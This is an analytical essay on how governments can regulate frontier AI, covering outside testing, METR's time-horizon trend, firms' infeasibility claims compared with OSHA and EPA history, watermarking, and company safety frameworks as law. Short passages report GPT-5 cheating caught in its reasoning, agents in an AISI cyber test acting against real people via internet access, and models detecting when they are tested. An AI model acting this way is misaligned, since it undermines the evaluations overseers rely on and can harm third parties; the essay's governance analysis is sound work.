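Outside testers sometimes have to trust the developer in turn. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

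Outsiders know least about models that developers use internally but have not released. METR's regular capability estimates cover public models, but the models that broke into Hugging Face included an internal prototype. Developers can also restrict parts of a model they release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to "trusted testers" at first. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also lets OpenAI choose who examines the capabilities most in need of scrutiny.

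Governments also have difficulty testing models themselves. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most evaluation work could resume. During the pause, the British government had less evidence of its own about some of the most dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which weakens even the evidence that firms hold.

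### A hundredfold in two years

Regulators must also keep up with a technology that changes while they write rules for it. METR's best-known measure of this pace is the time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models have reached up to 27 hours.

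Suppose a rule takes 24 months to get from first draft to enforcement. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 102), to roughly 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

Any part of the rule that mentions a particular level of ability would quickly become outdated. If the draft required extra safeguards for any model that could complete 40-hour tasks, the best public models would pass that level in about two months. Duties to keep records, report incidents or admit inspectors mention no level of ability and could last for years. The figure is therefore a reason to put the technical details where an agency can change them easily, and it does not show that legislation is hopeless. Frequent changes carry a risk, though, because an agency that has to revise its thresholds every few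 months will often ask the developers what the new ones should be.

Speed also makes delays in information more serious. A six-month delay would hardly matter in an industry whose products take a decade to change. But if an AI developer uses a model internally for six months before release, and its internal models follow the same trend, a regulator who sees only public models is 1.7 doublings behind. The developer's best model can then complete tasks about three times as long as any the regulator has seen.

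But a hundredfold increase in task length does not mean a hundredfold increase in ability or danger. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, using 228 tasks and 26 models, that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. METR's figure would therefore give no basis for a rule that demanded a hundred times more protection after 24 months.

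The growth rate is fairly robust to the details of METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% change would matter over 24 months, since the hundredfold increase would become about 67-fold with a longer doubling time or 170-fold with a shorter one. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace this would shift the date when models pass a given level by only about four months.

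It is more doubtful whether the pace will last. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which would give less than a sixteenfold increase over 24 months. The trend also describes tasks whose answers are easy to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

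Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the companies' figures grew as fast as the extrapolations, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly, so a hundredfold increase in two years is probably too high an estimate for everyday work. But OpenAI and Google supplied the data for this check, and a regulator trying to measure how fast AI is changing would have to start from the same companies' figures.

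### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026, AI developers held information that governments urgently needed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check how quickly they reported the weaknesses.

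The companies chose when to approach officials and which government to tell. They then shared control with the US government, consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said questions about who had made it were for the US National Security Agency (NSA).

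The public got a confusing account. On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

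Officials had much less trouble assessing the finding itself than one might expect, because any competent expert can check a mathematical weakness, however strange the system that found it, and both agencies employ such experts. They depended on the companies to come forward, but once they had the details they could judge the finding for themselves. They have nothing comparable to check when a developer says its model is safe to release. They also can't learn from a valid discovery what else the model behind it can do.

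The companies can be more open when less is at stake. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two attacks that affected no systems in use, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. The December discovery concerned algorithms that people rely on now. Secrecy was probably right in that case, but it leaves outsiders with the least evidence about some of the most important findings.

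### The case that AI is unusually visible

Released AI models are easier to examine than many older products. A bank's customers cannot try out its risk model, and no passenger could have tested MCAS. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot thousands of times and publish the answers. Researchers can also study the inside of an open-weight model and change it without asking the developer. Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's tests and known faults, often including unflattering results.

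AI companies also look for faults in their rivals' models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, while two other OpenAI models were more vulnerable to simulated abuse. Governments also have their own evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

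Outsiders also debate this evidence quickly and in public. Cotra and Mowshowitz both published detailed readings of METR's study within four days, and Naam used the companies' own data to argue against forecasts of rapid progress. Outsiders can seldom challenge bank examiners this way because bank supervision is mostly confidential.

Most of this visibility begins when a company releases a model. The two companies tested only each other's public models, and the developer decides what goes into a system card. Researchers may learn a lot from open-weight models about how such systems fail in general, but not what a closed model did during training. Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but regulators can't count on them. Boeing's staff, for example, kept silent about the simulator test of MCAS. Regulators probably depend less on firms for facts about released AI models than the FAA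 depended on Boeing for facts about MCAS, though they may well be more dependent when a model is unreleased.

### How to compare AI with finance and aviation

It would be useful to compare how long regulators in each industry take to learn of a danger after the firm first sees signs of it. The FAA still did not know about Boeing's 2012 simulator test when the first aircraft crashed six years later. OpenAI took three months to disclose what its staff saw in late May, and admitted in the same report that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The AI delay was shorter, but three months is most of a doubling period at METR's estimated pace. Both cases also came to light because something had gone wrong. A fair comparison would need many incidents from each industry, including minor ones that inspectors found on their own.

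Measuring the effect of inherent opacity would take an experiment. Researchers could give independent experts complete records on an AI model, a bank's risk model and an aircraft system, and ask whether each is safe enough to approve. If the experts agreed with each other about the AI model but disagreed with its developer, the regulator would have an ordinary problem that skilled staff could solve. If they disagreed with each other far more about the AI model than about the other two, that would support the idea that inherent opacity makes dependence worse for AI. Researchers could then tell half of a group of officials which interpretation was the firm's. If this moved officials towards the firm's view more for AI than for banks or aircraft, opacity would be affecting their judgement as well as their access to facts.

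Testing developers' predictions would show how much they know about how their models will behave. Bank supervisors can compare the losses a bank's model predicted with the losses that followed. Before each release, AI developers and outside experts could likewise record which failures they expect and how often, then check their forecasts a year later. If developers did much better than the outsiders, they would have private knowledge that a regulator should try to obtain. If they did no better, regulators would have little reason to defer to them about their models' behavior.

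## When firms say a rule is technically impossible

Regulators most need to know how far to trust an infeasibility claim, which is a developer's statement that it cannot meet a proposed requirement, either technically or at a bearable cost. Firms have an obvious reason to exaggerate such claims, and the cheap-talk model explains why regulators should discount them. But firms are sometimes right, and a rule that they cannot meet does not protect anyone.

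### Four meanings of "impossible"

A requirement is impossible in principle if it conflicts with mathematics, physics or another requirement in the same rule. The right evidence for such a claim is a proof, or an argument that any competent expert can check without the firm's data. Experts should examine the assumptions closely, because a proof that no method works every time does not rule out meeting a rule that only requires a method that usually works.

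Other requirements are impossible only with present methods. A firm that claims this should show what it tried, how those attempts failed and what would have to improve. The claim can go out of date, sometimes within months.

Often a firm could comply but thinks compliance would cost too much. It should then provide its accounts and suppliers' prices, and the regulator should compare the cost with the benefit to the public.

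Finally, some firms may be able to comply while others cannot, because of what they sell or how they sell it. Comparing firms can show whether this is so. If it is, lawmakers have to decide whether to exempt the firms that cannot comply or let their products leave the market.

Firms gain by calling a rule impossible when it is only expensive. An official who hears that a rule will cost $200 million asks whether it is worth that much, but may simply drop a rule described as impossible.

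### Vinyl chloride, cotton dust and lead

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas that doctors linked in the early 1970s to a rare liver cancer in factory workers. In 1974 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry said the new limit was infeasible, and OSHA's own technical consultant agreed.

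Both were wrong. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by the US Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, found that the main industries complied fully within 18 months, at about a quarter of the predicted cost. They mostly used methods people had already discussed, such as improving ventilation and reducing leaks. But within a year of the rule, a company was also selling a new "stripping" process that nobody had foreseen, which reduced exposure and improved production.

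| Rule | Change in limit | Predicted cost | Actual spending | Did firms meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | 500 to 1 part per million | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Yes, within 18 months |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | 1,000 to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn making | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Yes |
| Lead in recycling smelters, 1978 | 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre | About $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | No |

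Cotton mills spent less than OSHA predicted partly because foreign competition was already forcing them to modernise, and the new machines were faster as well as cleaner.

In the lead case the doubters were largely right. Most people involved agreed that smelters could get down to about 100 micrograms, but OSHA expected new smelting technology to help and gave the industry five years to reach 50. The only American smelter to use one of the promising processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still unavailable in 1994. By then most plants still exceeded even the old limit of 200. They had relied on respirators and better hygiene, which helped reduce the lead in workers' blood. OSHA's enforcement was also weak and the price of lead had collapsed, so the industry's failure to meet the limit does not prove that 50 was unattainable.

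The smelters spent less than a seventh of the estimated cost of the lead rule because they did not comply with it. Their low spending therefore does not show that the estimate was exaggerated.

The lead rule was unusual. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the outcomes of eight OSHA rules and found that when OSHA judged a rule feasible, it usually was. OSHA tended to assume that firms would add conventional equipment to existing plants and paid little attention to new technology. The review suggests that in a few cases, a closer look at new technology might have justified stricter limits.

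### Who has to prove it

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars 90% by 1975. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call rules like this "technology-forcing", because firms have to develop new technology to comply. Congress knew the carmakers might fail, so it let them apply for a one-year suspension if they could establish that the technology was not available, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question independently.

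The EPA turned down all five manufacturers that applied in 1972, and four of them went to court. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply.

The EPA filled this gap with a prediction, multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for how the equipment would age. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, under the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's would give 0.75. The EPA never explained why the equipment would not deteriorate.

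The court divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce their data first, because they held it. An agency that wanted to overrule the data with a prediction then had to show that its method was reliable. The companies had to prove that compliance was more likely than not impossible, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The court sent the case back to the EPA instead of ordering a suspension, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

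The judges reached this standard by comparing the harm that each possible mistake could do. The Academy expected a year's delay to add little pollution, while refusing a delay that turned out to be necessary could eliminate many jobs. A refusal could also hurt the most advanced company. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If the EPA refused a delay until Ford had equipped its factories, then relaxed the limits because General Motors could not meet them, Ford would be left selling cars that performed worse than its rival's.

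Courts have not always put as much of the burden on the agency. When the plastics industry challenged the vinyl chloride limit, another appeals court upheld it. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011), an Environmental Law Reporter comment that also covers that ruling, argues that the court in effect made the industry prove the limit unattainable. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the court had simply found OSHA's evidence good enough. Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a rule is feasible, which is common with frontier AI. The rule would then survive if firms had to prove it impossible, but not if the regulator had to prove it possible.

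### Were the carmakers right?

They were partly right. According to Honda's *The CVCC Engine*, the EPA tested three cars with the company's new low-pollution engine between 7 and 14 December 1972. The engine met the 1975 limits, and one of the cars had already run 50,000 miles. Lawyers for the American carmakers argued their case in court four days later. But Honda had put the engine in a small Nissan, so the test did not show that the American carmakers could meet the limits across their whole range by 1975.

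Congress delayed the limits in 1974 and again in 1977, according to the EPA's timeline, *Milestones*. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, and by then Congress had relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. The carmakers had good grounds for disputing the date, but not the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits the law, despite the delays, with leading manufacturers to introduce catalytic converters in 1975 and improve them in 1981.

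International Harvester was right that its light trucks would miss the 1975 limits. The trucks needed powerful engines to haul heavy loads, and even the EPA did not dispute the claim. The court decided that Congress had meant the limits for passenger cars, and excluded light trucks from them.

Carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule at about the same time. The safety agency told them to protect front-seat passengers automatically in a crash by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. The companies had airbags by then, but the programme faltered for years. Lee and colleagues describe an explanation by David Gerard and Lester Lave, who argue that carmakers had more to gain from pressing the safety agency than the EPA, because the safety agency could postpone its own deadline while the EPA needed an act of Congress. Lee and colleagues think this neglects how hard the technology was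 to develop.

### What the cost studies leave out

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules. The predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. These predictions came from regulators, not firms, although people sometimes cite results like these as evidence that industry exaggerates costs.

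Total cost can also mislead, as it did for lead. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 10,000 tons of pollution for $20 million, or $2,000 a ton. If half the firms ignore the rule, it removes 5,000 tons for $10 million. The total is half the forecast, but each ton still costs $2,000 and the public gets half the benefit. Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of cost per unit for EPA and OSHA rules were too low about as often as they were too high.

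The working paper behind the study, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), gives some examples of industry's own forecasts. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. The paper also points out that an honest forecast can prove too high if firms protest and win a delay, because they then have longer to find a cheaper method. The chemical that replaced ozone-damaging gases in most new American car air conditioners had no commercial production process in 1986, when the EPA first estimated the cost of phasing those gases out. Extra time does not always help, though. Vehicle inspection programmes started late and still cost more than the EPA had predicted.

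A more serious problem is that nobody can test a rule that regulators abandoned. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) looked at the realised costs of 13 major EPA rules, but they could study only rules that the agency had issued. Suppose firms call 100 rules impossible and are right about 50. Regulators drop 40 of those 50, along with 20 of the 50 that the firms are wrong about. The firms are wrong about 30 of the 40 rules that survive, so researchers who studied only those rules would find the firms wrong 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

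The record is therefore good evidence that infeasibility claims can be badly wrong, even when an outside consultant agrees with them, but we can't use it to estimate how often they are wrong.

### Training AI without copyrighted material

OpenAI told a House of Lords committee, in written evidence published in January 2024, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that copyright covers nearly everything people write, and that a model trained only on very old books would not meet modern needs.

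In June 2025 a group led by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that was either out of copyright or openly licensed. The group trained two fairly small models on it, which performed about as well as similarly sized models that Meta had trained on ordinary web data and released in 2023. This shows that a useful model can be trained without unlicensed text. OpenAI's claim was about leading models, however, and remains unrefuted because nobody has trained a leading model this way.

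OpenAI's wording also conflated training without copyrighted text and training only on text whose owners have given permission. These are different requirements, because most openly licensed text is still under copyright. Training a frontier model without any copyrighted text may well be hopeless, but getting permission is largely a matter of finding the owners and paying them, and OpenAI has itself bought licences from several large publishers. The committee should have asked how much licensing would cost.

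### Shutting down open models

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly. Critics said this would cripple open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded an AI company, was one of the best-known critics and warned about a mandatory "kill switch".

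A developer cannot switch off copies of a model once people have downloaded its weights, so the technical point is correct. But the objection no longer applied to the bill, because the sponsor had already narrowed the duty to models and copies that the developer still controlled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them, so the veto did not settle the argument about shutdown. The amendment left the state with no way to stop copies of a dangerous open model. Only companies that keep their weights private could have complied with a stricter bill that covered every copy. Such a bill would have forced lawmakers to decide openly whether to allow open models that powerful.

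### Marking AI-generated text

The EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and the marking must be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". According to the law firm COBALT, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission has published guidelines to help companies comply.

One common way to mark text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the model favour one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words, usually between 86 and 114, so a text with 140 is almost certainly marked. But if someone rewrites that text with another model and only a quarter of the excess survives, it will contain about 110 favoured words, and about 9% of ordinary texts would have at least that many. Short answers are difficult to identify even when nobody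 changes them. A marked reply of 20 words might contain 14 favoured words, and about 6% of ordinary replies of that length would contain at least 14.

OpenAI said in 2024 that its text watermark was highly accurate but that people could defeat it by translating or rewording the text. That is a fair description of the technical limit, but it was not the only reason OpenAI held the tool back. The Wall Street Journal reported that a company survey had found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would be put off by the watermark. Google built a watermark into its Gemini chatbot and reported that users' ratings did not noticeably fall in a trial on about 20 million responses.

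Companies can therefore mark long passages that nobody alters, but they cannot yet make marks that survive determined rewriting. The Act's wording allows for this, but it also means that regulators will have to decide year after year what is "technically feasible", and much of their evidence will come from the companies that have to comply.

### Scanning encrypted messages

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the regulator Ofcom to order a messaging service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. Both said they could not scan messages without breaking this protection, and would not weaken it for British users.

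Dozens of British academics who study security and cryptography made the same objection in an open letter. A phone can scan a picture before encrypting it, but the sender can then no longer be sure that nobody else can inspect the message, and whoever controls the list of forbidden pictures could add others to it. Better engineering is unlikely to remove this conflict between detecting forbidden pictures and keeping messages private.

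Two senior technical officials from British intelligence disagreed, arguing in 2022 that scanning on the phone could be safe in many situations. Apple had announced such a system in 2021, but researchers soon produced harmless images that its matching software confused with each other, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would order scanning only where it was technically feasible and accurate enough. The power to order scanning stayed in the Act. Of the four AI cases, the firms' claim is strongest in this one. Academics may share the companies' attachment to privacy, so their agreement alone is not decisive, but anyone with the relevant training can check the argument without seeing a company's files.

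### The EU's postponement

The European Union has since delayed a large part of its AI law without much argument about technical limits. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI would have applied. As the National Law Review explains, the regulation postponed the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

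According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the reason is that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities need to be in place before enforcement begins. The high-risk duties include managing risks, keeping logs, letting people oversee the system and making it suitably accurate. Companies can already do all of these things, but they lacked an agreed measure of "suitably". The European standards bodies should have supplied one in 2025 but were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, it can still comply, but it has to defend its own methods and may guess wrong, which is hardest on small firms.

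Unfinished standards therefore justified some delay for duties such as accuracy, where a company could spend a lot on the wrong tests. They were a much weaker reason to postpone record-keeping, which a company can start without knowing the final details. The Act also allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies failed to deliver. Industry supplies many of the experts who draft the standards, so it can benefit from delays in a process it helps to run, although the delays alone don't show that anyone stalled on purpose.

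The Commission first proposed that the duties begin once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The adopted law instead sets a fixed timeline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This is better, because slow work on the standards no longer determines when the duties begin. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, companies will still complain after the standards are finished, and will ask for another delay in 2027.

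### Testing an infeasibility claim

A regulator can test these claims without knowing as much as the firm. It can start by asking people with no stake in the answer to check the firm's proof or repeat its failed attempt. These reviewers should include specialists in new methods as well as in the industry's usual ones, since OSHA's consultant on vinyl chloride was as mistaken as the industry.

The regulator should also find out whether any rival already does what the firm calls impossible, and run its own tests on the rival's product, as the EPA did with Honda's. One success shows that the task is possible for somebody, and the regulator and the firm can then discuss cost and which products differ from the rival's. If no rival has done it, that proves less, because perhaps nobody had a reason to try.

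Next, the firm should commit to a standard it can meet and a date for meeting it. While Ford was fighting the 1975 limits, it proposed an interim standard of 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, about half what the rules allowed for 1974 cars. A regulator can turn an offer like that into a binding minimum while the argument about the full limit continues.

If the claim still stands, the firm should get a waiver that expires on a fixed date unless it proves its case again with new evidence. The judges in the car case thought such a limited exemption makes it easier to enforce a strict rule on everyone else. The regulator should decide before the most capable firms have paid to comply. The airbag story suggests that the regulator should not be able to extend the waiver on its own.

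For AI-generated text, this would mean requiring every large provider to watermark long passages now, since Google already does. Providers could get a one-year waiver for short answers and for text that users have reworded. To renew it, they would have to give independent researchers their best watermark and let them try to remove it.

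## Should developers' own safety frameworks be the model for law?

Developers' own safety frameworks are an attractive starting point for lawmakers because a developer can hardly call a duty impossible if it already performs it. California, New York and the EU have all built rules around these frameworks. But lawmakers who borrow a framework may also adopt the company's view of which risks matter and how much risk is acceptable.

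### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing such policies. Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

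A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind by February 2025. Each company would choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Governments then began to write the practice into law. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published on 10 July 2025 sets out how a safety framework can meet that duty. Signing is voluntary but gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and amended it in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely.

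In a February post, Anthropic (2026) says that the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform all three. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI's documents show how closely the laws fit existing practice. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework's descriptions of the most dangerous biological and cyber abilities match those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) almost word for word, so OpenAI could supply thresholds it already had when the laws called for them.

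After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom also sought advice from a group of academics that included Fei-Fei Li. The group was not a developer's policy team, though Li's AI company gave it a tie to the industry. Its June 2025 report recommended public disclosure and outside verification, and SB 53's sponsor drew on that report.

### Who chose the terms and thresholds

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. With 20,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would reach the American threshold in about 145 days and the European one in about two weeks.

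The American threshold of 10^26 operations appeared as an example in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. The paper also did much to spread the term "frontier AI", which it used for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its authors, along with academics and think-tank researchers. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold survived in state law.

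Company staff who wanted to escape regulation would probably not have proposed a threshold that mainly catches their own employers. But those employers may have gained in a less obvious way, because a law about "frontier AI" covers what the most advanced models might do in future and leaves the everyday harms of weaker systems, such as biased hiring software, to other laws. The EU has such a law but has postponed it, and many American states have nothing comparable.

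### What the laws took over and what they added

The table compares the two best-known company frameworks with the rules that followed.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | EU code | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by unsupervised models, escape from control |
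| Severity | "Catastrophic", with no general figure | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident |
| Who sets the acceptable level | Chief executive and a designated officer, sometimes with the board | Company leadership | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | The company |
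| Who checks | Outside reviewers in limited cases | Outside testers if the company thinks they are needed | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | State officials, with no compulsory outside testing |
| Penalty for breach | None of its own | None of its own | Up to 3% of turnover, under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

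In every column, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU code comes closest to an outside limit, because the AI Office sees the company's reasons and can challenge them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not set a level of safety that models must meet. It also omits the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. The EU code keeps a version of that promise by allowing signatories to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

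California's SB 53 did add things that a company cannot create by itself, including penalties and legal protection for whistleblowers. It also set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which counts economic damage as severe only in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under SB 53, $10 billion of damage could be catastrophic.

OpenAI's compliance document uses California's $1 billion figure but summarises the human toll as more than 50 "fatalities", whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An incident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody could meet the legal definition, but a reader of OpenAI's summary might not realise it. Officials who learn the law from companies' compliance documents could pick up small errors like this one.

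### The case for borrowing

Companies have tried some of these duties and found they work. To meet its own standard for models that might help amateurs build biological weapons, Anthropic developed software that checks users' questions and the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. It switched the software on in May 2025. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable and that its policy pushed staff to build these safeguards. Lawmakers could hardly have specified such filters in 2023, when nobody had built them at this scale.

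Even non-binding goals can have an effect. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system that finds ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October 2026. Anthropic designed the comparison and graded the result itself, which makes this weaker evidence than an outside test. But publishing a goal with a date at least gives critics something to check.

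Borrowing from developers' frameworks is also quick. OpenAI published a broadly similar policy within a few months of Anthropic's first one, and companies that already had a framework when SB 53 took effect did not have to write one from scratch. A detailed public standard would probably have taken years, as the EU's delays in producing standards for high-risk AI suggest.

The most important argument for doing so is that a law can make a company's promises binding. A company that commits in its framework to testing every new model for a certain ability, and then skips the test, now risks a penalty in California as well as bad publicity. But the $1 million penalty is small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, while the EU's penalty of 3% of revenue would be $300 million.

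### Harms outside the list

A company that writes its own list of risks can also remove risks from it. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, the risk that models would change people's beliefs on a large scale, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. OpenAI now tracks a risk in its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

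The reasoning is respectable, but the criteria capture sudden disasters better than slow harms. Suppose that AI-written propaganda gradually made elections less fair over ten years. No single moment would count as the disaster, and nobody could easily measure how much the model had contributed, so the harm could be serious and still not meet OpenAI's criteria.

The EU code brought harmful manipulation back by making it one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 covers it but calls the company's approach "exploratory". The document sets three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. Although the code has not yet produced a threshold for this risk, it is still the best example of a law correcting a company's list rather than copying it.

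Critics of the code think it corrected too little. Birhane and colleagues write that drafters diluted it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The drafts partly support this claim. The first draft, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies might consider. Under the final code, companies are to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they have to assess a risk to those rights fully only if they themselves conclude that it is systemic.

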